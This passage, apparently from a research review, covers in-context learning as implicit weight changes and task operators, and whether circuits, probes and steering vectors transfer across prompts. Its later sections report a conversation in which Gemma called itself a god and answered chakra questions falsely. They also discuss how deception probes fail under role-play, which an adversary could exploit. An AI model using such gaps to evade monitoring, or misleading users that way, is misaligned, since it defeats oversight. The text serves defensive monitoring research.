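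A change of bias does work for every query. Many MLPs add a stored vector, the bias, after multiplying by $W$, and adding $W\delta$ to it has the same effect inside the MLP as shifting the input by $\delta$. So when demonstrations only add a constant vector, the simplest form of shallow adaptation, they are equivalent to one fixed change of parameters. In this case, it is correct to say both that the prompt installs new weights and that it merely shifts the representation.

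### An identity that holds for any prompt

Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit because the model never carries it out. They point out that the identity holds for prompts that contain no task and for models with random weights. It also holds if a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, replaces the attention layer. Since the identity also applies to models that can't learn in context, it cannot by itself explain in-context learning.

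They also rewrite the weight changes as a form of gradient descent, with one step per prompt token. They acknowledge that this is mostly algebra, since any change can be written as a gradient step on a suitable loss. For instance, changing a weight from 5 to 7 is one step of size 1 on the loss $-2w$. In the construction for linear attention, by contrast, the loss is the model's error on the demonstrations, so describing the change as gradient descent is informative.

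Their experiments offer some evidence for a similar connection with ordinary attention. They compared the implicit changes in a transformer trained on linear regression with the changes from fine-tuning its MLP on the same examples. The two reduced test error in similar ways, and their directions were closely aligned. The implicit changes also stabilized as the prompt grew when the model used attention, but not when it used a recurrent network. These findings describe how the changes behave, which the identity does not specify, but they come from models trained on regression rather than text.

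Two later papers generalized the identity. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to every token position and every block, with a separate $\Delta W$ for each position, and checked it on small regression models. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to the architectures of current language models, including models without bias terms.

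In one test, Goldwaser and colleagues asked the language model Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, they ran the model on the full text and recorded its states. They then calculated weight changes that would reproduce these states and ran the changed model without the preceding text. At 32-bit precision, the changed model chose the same token as the original every time. At 16-bit precision, the two agreed 87.5% of the time, and a numerically more stable formula raised this to 100%. The test shows that the formula works despite rounding errors, but it couldn't have revealed anything about mechanism, because the weight changes were calculated from the states they had to reproduce.

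Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many different weight changes would give the same output, and that in theory a change to the last layer alone could replace the whole prompt. They prefer small changes spread over all the layers, partly because these are easier to interpret. Since the researcher partly chooses which layers to change, the location of a weight change is not evidence of where the model uses the demonstrations.

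The need to recalculate the weight changes at every step doesn't support their view of the model as reconfiguring itself for each prediction. In the two-dimensional example, the formula also required a new matrix for each query, even though the demonstrations had added the same vector every time.

### One weight change for a whole task

A more informative claim is that a single change can stand in for the prompt on every query. Within one layer of linear attention this is true, because the head's output can be regrouped as

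$$\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q$$

and the matrix in brackets comes from the demonstrations alone. With ordinary attention, the normalisation makes each demonstration's weight depend on the query in a more complicated way, so one matrix can usually only approximate the effect.

Dherin and colleagues tried such an approximation, which they call a thought patch, in a one-layer transformer trained on regression. They fitted one weight change to as many as 100 queries and tested it on 100 others. The more queries they fitted, the closer the patched model came to the model given the demonstrations.

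Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied the method to Gemma 3 1B, mostly with instructions instead of demonstrations. In each layer, they compared the attention output with and without the prompt. They averaged the difference over many examples to get a fixed vector, much like the shared part that Gröger and colleagues measured, and used a least-squares fit to get a fixed matrix. They then removed the prompt and ran the model with the vector and matrix.

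| Task | With the prompt | Fixed weight change, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Made-up dictionary, 32 entries | 100% | 91% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

Ten examples were enough for the weight change to replace the instruction completely on arithmetic, but on capitals it lost about 40% of the model's accuracy. The instruction may affect countries such as France and Kenya too differently for one weight change to reproduce both effects, or the method may have failed to find the right change. The dictionary results make the second explanation plausible, because accuracy fell sharply when questions were worded differently from those used for fitting. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting.

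The dictionary also shows that a fixed weight change, like Gröger and colleagues' trained shift, can store associations that the model had not learned before.

### Task operators

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, look for stability in the attention heads. They start from the familiar equation for a single head, written as

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

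where $u'$ is what the head would output if it ignored the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of attention left for the other tokens, and $b$ is what the demonstrations contribute. The equation holds exactly for every query. An expression of this form, a scaling plus a shift, is called affine.

The attention part of a layer next multiplies its heads' outputs by a stored matrix. We can therefore say either that the prompt scaled and shifted the heads' outputs and left the matrix unchanged, or that it rescaled the matrix and changed its bias. The implied weight change is much narrower than the one PromptPath makes, because the rescaling can only reduce each head's usual contribution.

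The algebra leaves open whether $w$ and $b$ are the same for different queries. Xiong and colleagues tested this on three tasks in four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the demonstrations fixed and measured both values for 32 queries at every combination of layer, token and head. On average, the standard deviation of $w$ was less than a tenth of its mean in 80.7% of these combinations, and the vectors $b$ had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in 92.1%. New demonstrations of the same task also gave similar values, with an average correlation of 0.984 for $w$.

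Xiong and colleagues interpret this agreement as evidence that the values reflect the task. But prompts for one task also share a template and a similar length, and many heads may respond mainly to these. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the values across tasks with the same template. The averages may also hide variation where it most affects accuracy. When the researchers estimated the values for one task from 24 queries instead of 8, the stability figures barely changed, but accuracy rose from 19.5% to 28.9%.

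### Replaying the transformation

A task operator consists of the average values of $w$ and $b$ for a task. Xiong and colleagues removed the demonstrations and applied the operator's scaling and shift in every layer. Each fixed token, such as "Input" or "Output", had its own values. All tokens in the query's content shared one set of values, and all generated tokens shared another. The table compares Qwen3-8B's accuracy under this method with its accuracy when given eight demonstrations.

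| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French words | 0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Singular to plural | 0% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Uppercase letters | 0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Removing repeated letters | 0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
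| School maths problems | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| Competition maths | 19.0% | 26.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| Graduate science questions | 21.2% | 22.7% | 19.7% | 33.3% | 34.9% |

The zeros in the first column are expected, because the prompts for those tasks contained no instructions to identify the task. The replay performs nearly as well as the demonstrations on most tasks, and its advantage over a task vector is largest for reversing a sequence and removing repeated letters. At least for these tasks, most of the benefit of demonstrations doesn't require a transformation tailored to each query.

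But similar accuracy doesn't prove that the model behaves the same way. On reversal, the replay did better than the demonstrations in both Llama models (51.6% against 48.4% in the larger one).

The gains on maths may partly reflect the form of the answer. Scoring used the text after "The answer is", a phrase that appeared in the demonstrations but not in the bare prompt. An operator taken from school maths raised Qwen3-4B's score on competition maths from 23.6% to 51.2%, the same gain as an operator taken from competition maths produced. Xiong and colleagues see this as a reusable component of step-by-step reasoning, but an operator that made the model end with the right phrase would also help on both tests.

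It is also unclear how much of the operator's success comes from its affine form, since it acts on many more tokens and layers than a task vector does. In Qwen3-4B, restricting the operator to the prompt's fixed tokens left translation accuracy at 67.2% but reduced reversal accuracy from 39.1% to 7.8%. Much of its advantage on reversal therefore comes from acting on the query's letters and the answer's tokens.

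Using only the scaling or only the shift at the fixed tokens gave 0% on all five tasks that don't involve reasoning. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model needs both. But the same model scored 94.5% on uppercase letters with a function vector, which is only an added constant. The failure of the shift alone must therefore depend at least partly on how they built or applied it. Adding a constant in every layer may disturb a model more than adding a better-chosen one in a single layer.

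### How sparse the operator is

Xiong and colleagues describe the layer-token pairs that matter as a sparse circuit specific to each task. They ranked all the pairs by how much the model's predictions worsened when they switched off the operator there, and kept only the highest-ranked ones. Keeping 1% of the pairs reduced accuracy to almost zero in nearly every case. Keeping about 20% worked nearly as well as keeping them all on the uppercase and reversal tasks.

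On the task of removing repeated letters, the smaller operator did even better. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6% with all the pairs and 82.8% with a fifth of them, so some of the discarded interventions had been lowering its score. But when the researchers chose the fraction on separate validation queries, they kept 67% of the pairs on average, which is not very sparse.

The ranking is more useful for comparing tasks. The three letter tasks used the same template and random sequences of the same eight letters, so their prompts differed mainly in the demonstrations. In Llama3.1-8B, the important places for the uppercase task were mostly fixed tokens in certain layers. For reversal, they also included the query's letters, and for removing repeated letters, they were mainly the answer's tokens in the middle layers. The demonstrations thus changed where their own influence mattered. This doesn't show that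 different components process the query, because the test only switches off what the demonstrations add and leaves the rest of the model running.

### Telling the two descriptions apart

Shifting the input to a fixed matrix can give the same output as changing the matrix and leaving the input alone, so theorists can describe one transformer in opposite terms and still agree on every number it produces. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) say that the context never affects the MLP's parameters. They attribute in-context learning to attention, which they interpret as solving a regression problem over the tokens. Dherin and colleagues treat the same MLP as if the context had updated its weights. Choosing between these descriptions, like choosing between one function and many, can't settle whether adaptation is shallow.

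Experiments can test whether one transformation works for every query in a task. The evidence so far is mixed. A fixed operator almost matched the demonstrations on translating words, but a fixed weight change lost much of the accuracy on capitals. A fixed transformation that works supports the shallow view in one respect, because the prompt's effect doesn't have to be recomputed for each query. We can equally describe the transformation as a new set of weights for the task.

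The accounts also predict different behaviour when a demonstration is wrong. Suppose a prompt for capitals contains "Japan: Japanese" in place of "Japan: Tokyo". If the model takes something like a gradient step, each demonstration counts in proportion to its similarity to the query, so the error should push "South Korea:" towards "Korean" more than it pushes "France:" towards "French". If the model only uses the demonstrations to infer which task is meant, the error should make the language task equally more probable for both countries. A researcher could measure this from the model's answers alone, after allowing for how strongly it already associates each country with its capital and its language.

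## Do interpretability findings made under one prompt hold under another?

A researcher who finds the attention heads that produce "Paris" after a few examples of countries and their capitals usually wants to know how the model names capitals in general. Researchers also usually want a probe, or a steering vector added to the model's activations to change its behaviour, to work beyond the prompt it was developed with. Findings made under one prompt should hold under others for the same task if prompts only identify the task. But if prompts reorganise the model's processing, researchers need to state which prompt they used for each finding and test it again under new ones.

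The shallow view offers less assurance about probes than about circuits, because it accepts that prompts change representations, and representations are what probes read. Suppose that a probe scores a state $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$ and reports "factual" when the score is positive. If a new prompt adds the same vector $\delta$ to every state, the score becomes

$$w \cdot (h+\delta) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot \delta$$

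Even the simplest kind of shallow adaptation can break a probe. With $w \cdot \delta = -3$, a state that scored 2 now scores −1, and the probe's output flips. A new threshold would repair the probe because all the scores have moved by the same amount, but the researcher would first have to notice the problem.

### One task in different wordings

Early evidence suggested that models reuse their components widely. Merullo and colleagues found that many of the attention heads in the circuit for indirect object identification played the same roles in a related task about coloured objects, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. In indirect object identification, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should answer "Mary".

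Recent studies ask whether even a single task keeps its circuit when the wording changes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the rule. They found a circuit for each variant by scoring the connections between components and keeping the top 5%. They then tested each circuit on other variants by its faithfulness,

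$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the model scores the correct answer above a wrong one, measured for the full model ($G$), with only the circuit active ($C$), and with everything disabled ($\varnothing$). If these margins are 5, 4 and −1, the circuit's faithfulness is 5/6, or 0.83.

Rai and colleagues also measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 70 have an index of 70/130, or 0.54. They counted a transfer as failed only if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the expected noise.

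| Result for a pair of variants | Number of pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit works on the other variant | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Circuits found under one wording worked under another in 172 of 272 transfers (63%), counting each direction separately. The failures can be large. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

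Overlap poorly predicts whether a circuit will transfer. Pairs that transferred in both directions had almost the same median overlap as pairs that transferred in only one direction, so a few missing connections may matter more than the total overlap.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a sharper division in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They gave GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) 1,000 prompts that required a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The book on the table", and traced a separate circuit for each prompt. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Noise in tracing single prompts can't explain the low overlap between groups, since it would also have reduced the overlap within them.

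Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express it in an unlimited number of templates. But those templates could still use only a few circuits, and in this experiment they fell into two groups. In the study by Rai and colleagues, all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants transferred in both directions. Some tasks may therefore need several circuits and others only one.

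Training a model with most of its weights set to zero did not clearly solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for different templates overlapped more in such models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The greater overlap may only mean that a model with fewer active weights uses each one for more purposes.

These results are direct evidence that wording can change which components matter, but they don't settle whether demonstrations do too. A new template changes the query as well as the words around it, and a question about the eighth box differs from one about the first even without any task cue. The France–Kenya comparison from the first section avoids this problem by changing only the demonstrations.

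### What counts as the same circuit

The answer depends heavily on the size of the parts that researchers compare. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once from whole heads and MLPs and once from individual neurons inside the MLPs. It kept the top 10% of parts for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of the task's prompts.

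When circuits were made of whole components, a task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt. This overlap is not strong evidence that findings carry over between prompts, because it arose largely from MLPs that appeared in the circuits whatever the task. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. When circuits were made of neurons, they were much more specific to their tasks, but coverage fell to 3.9%.

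The method used to find circuits matters as much. Two methods found circuits for the same task with a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while one of those methods found circuits for different tasks with an index of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so overlap figures from different studies aren't directly comparable.

Even a head used under two prompts may respond to different information in each. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what they call signals, the parts of a head's input that cause it to attend to a particular word. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed clearly separate groups based on the order of the names. One head in the tenth layer copies the correct name in both orders, but the signals that direct its attention differ.

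In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. In "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so the copying head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. The finding that the signals differ between the two prompts doesn't depend on the descriptions.

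A circuit diagram that lists only heads would therefore overstate the agreement between the two prompts. The description "this head copies the recipient's name" holds for both prompts, but "this head copies the second name" holds for only one. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by surface wording instead of name order, so the prompt differences that matter in one model may not matter in another.

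Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model reused components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but some signals were specific to a language. This fits part of the shallow view, since the same components handle different information. It also means that a finding about the components can hold under another prompt even when a finding about the information does not.

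### Instructions and demonstrations

A user can also ask for a capital with an instruction instead of demonstrations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* whether a model represents a task the same way under both kinds of prompt. They extended the method of Todd and colleagues to extract function vectors from instructions, and tested it on about 50 simple datasets.

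Adding the instruction vectors to prompts with no instruction or demonstration raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But these vectors came mostly from different heads than the vectors for demonstrations. Of the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt, only seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. That is more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share fewer than one on average. Still, a researcher who identified the important heads using demonstrations would miss most of those that matter under instructions.

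Davidson and colleagues also took the heads found with one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and built vectors from those heads' activations under the other kind. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually less when they combined instruction heads with demonstration activations than when they did the reverse. Findings may therefore transfer better from instructions to demonstrations than from demonstrations to instructions.

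Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the benefit may come from the stronger intervention.

Yang and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary words it most promotes and looked for heads whose words describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head promoted "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after demonstrations of capitals. The same head promoted "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. On average, 73% of such heads were common to instructions and demonstrations.

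They also inserted the heads' average activations into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts, while activations from a related task, naming the currency, did not. This is good evidence for a task representation that doesn't depend on the style of prompt. But the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

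The two studies selected heads differently, so they don't contradict each other. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, regardless of what the heads' outputs meant. Yang and colleagues chose heads whose outputs matched a list of words for the task, which favours heads that behave alike under both prompts. Their criterion was also lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched the list on at least 10% of prompts. A model could easily have some heads that produce words for the task under any prompt and others that respond only to demonstrations.

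### Similar accuracy with different geometry

Prompts can also differ in how they arrange the representations of the query. Kirsanov and colleagues had models sort sentences into five emotions and measured manifold capacity at each layer, which is how easily a linear readout could separate the categories. A higher capacity means that the states for "joy", for example, are closer together or farther from the states for "anger".

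Demonstrations made the categories easier to separate in the query sentence's tokens, starting in the early and middle layers. An instruction had little effect there and mainly changed the last token, where the model writes its answer. Trained soft prompts acted mostly in later layers. The methods reached broadly similar accuracy, so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed these differences.

In the task-vector experiments of Hendel and colleagues, a model could name capitals without any change to the states of "France". The geometry shows that ordinary demonstrations do change the query's states, at least when the query is a whole sentence. But this change depended little on the rule demonstrated. It was nearly the same with correct labels, shuffled labels and arbitrary letters, and demonstrations about a sentence's topic also made its emotion easier to read from the states. Much of the effect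 seems to come from the model having read similar sentences.

The measure also does not show whether one probe would work under both kinds of prompt. It estimates how well the best readout for each prompt could do, and those readouts may differ. Suppose joy and anger lie on the left and right under an instruction but at the top and bottom after demonstrations. They are equally easy to separate in both cases, but a probe that separates them by left-right position would fail after demonstrations.

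Good separation doesn't guarantee good answers. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the examples in the prompt, while separation at the final layer hardly changed. A probe might therefore outperform the model, as Bhatia and colleagues found.

### A probe whose meaning changes during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed probe directly in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, pairing each question with both answers. They trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers from the model's state at the word "yes" or "no".

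To follow the probe through a conversation, they computed a margin,

$$\sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −2, that question contributes 5. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate the false answers as more factual.

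The first test used a short prompt that declared an "opposite day" and showed the model giving false answers. Under this prompt, the margin became negative. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one on questions with and without the prompt, to find a direction that tracked factuality in both cases.

They then replayed two conversations, one in which the model discussed its own consciousness and one in which it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The new probe kept working on general science questions, but its margin became negative on questions related to the conversation. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

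A constant shift at the layer where the probe reads could not have caused this reversal. If the conversation adds $\delta$ to the state for both answers, the difference between their scores stays the same:

$$w \cdot (h^{+} + \delta) - w \cdot (h^{-} + \delta) = w \cdot (h^{+} - h^{-})$$

The conversation must therefore have changed the states for true and false answers differently. A constant shift in an earlier layer could still have caused this, because later layers are nonlinear. But adjusting the threshold could not fix the probe, because it now ranks the answers in the wrong order.

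Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing. When the model played two characters arguing about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth with each change of speaker. Science-fiction stories on related topics changed it much less. On this reading, the direction may always have represented "what the current speaker would assert", which matches "factual" only when the speaker is a truthful assistant. The label "factual" would then be wrong even if the direction's meaning never changed.

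The evidence comes from only a few conversations, and whether a model has conscious experiences is open to dispute. The chakra conversation shows the same reversal, and its correct answers are less ambiguous. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so a probe that stays reliable in a small model may not stay reliable in a larger one.

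Park and colleagues found that a model's representations can reorganise to match the structure of its prompt. When the prompt was a random walk over a grid, the representations came to reflect the grid. Lampinen and colleagues relate this finding to their own newer results, which show that a few turns of ordinary conversation can also change how a model represents a topic.

### Reading, steering and auditing

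A tool that identifies the current task from heads found with demonstrations may therefore miss the same task when a user gives it as an instruction. Davidson and colleagues warn of this problem for monitoring, for example when users disguise a task or present it in a mixture of forms. Heads that name the task in words are a better starting point, but they would miss any task that the model doesn't represent that way. PromptPath's routing weights would need the same test across prompts before anyone could rely on them to identify a task.

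Yang and colleagues fixed some failed prompts by steering the model, strengthening the heads that name the task. Moderately strengthening the heads for Python switched the model from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but strengthening them too much made it repeat the word "Python". The right strength may therefore need testing under each prompt. Function vectors can also transfer between versions of a model. Davidson and colleagues improved several original models with instruction vectors taken from versions trained to follow instructions.

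A steering intervention can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In some of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the same intervention changed the model's behaviour in opposite ways at different points in a conversation. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. These cases show that reversals are possible, but not how common they are.

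The consequences for audits are less certain. An auditor might train a deception probe under a neutral system prompt, while the company deploys the model with one that makes it a sales agent or a fictional character. None of these studies tested such an audit, so any conclusion is an inference. The role-play results are a reason for concern, because a system prompt can assign a role. But stories had little effect on the factuality probe, and a system prompt might be more like a story than like a long conversation.

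Until someone measures this, auditors who rely on model internals should state the system prompt they used and repeat their main tests under the prompts the company intends to deploy. They also need repeated samples under one prompt as a baseline, since circuits can change even when researchers draw new examples from the same source.

### When partial transfer is enough

A defender of these methods could reply that a probe that catches most deceptive answers would be useful even if it failed on some prompts, especially alongside other checks. Researchers could also train it on many kinds of prompt. Results from Rai and colleagues lend this some support. A circuit found on an equal mixture of arithmetic and object-and-box questions had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the first and 0.70 on the second, even though neither task's own circuit worked on the other. The mixed circuit seems to combine parts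 of two mechanisms. That makes it a poor explanation of either task, but a circuit that covers both might be enough for monitoring.

But failures may be concentrated where the monitor matters most. A hypothetical probe that catches 80% of deceptive answers in ordinary conversations and 30% in role-play would catch 77.5% overall if 5% of deceptive answers occurred in role-play, but 55% if half did. Someone trying to make the model deceive users could choose role-play because the probe catches less there. Adding one kind of unusual prompt to the training data is also not always enough. The factuality probe handled opposite day but still failed in the later conversations.

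A good test would leave whole families of prompts out of the probe's training data, such as role-play, foreign-language prompts and long technical conversations. Researchers would then keep the probe and its threshold unchanged and report the detection and false-alarm rates separately for each family left out. They should include prompts that change how the model behaves, because a probe can look stable if the test prompts hardly affect the model.

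Where the probe fails, they could first adjust only its threshold and then, if necessary, retrain it on the new prompts. If a new threshold restores its performance, the prompts may differ by little more than a constant shift. If only retraining works, the information is still present but in a different direction, so the monitor needs labelled examples from each new family of prompts. If retraining fails too, a linear probe at that layer may not work under those prompts.
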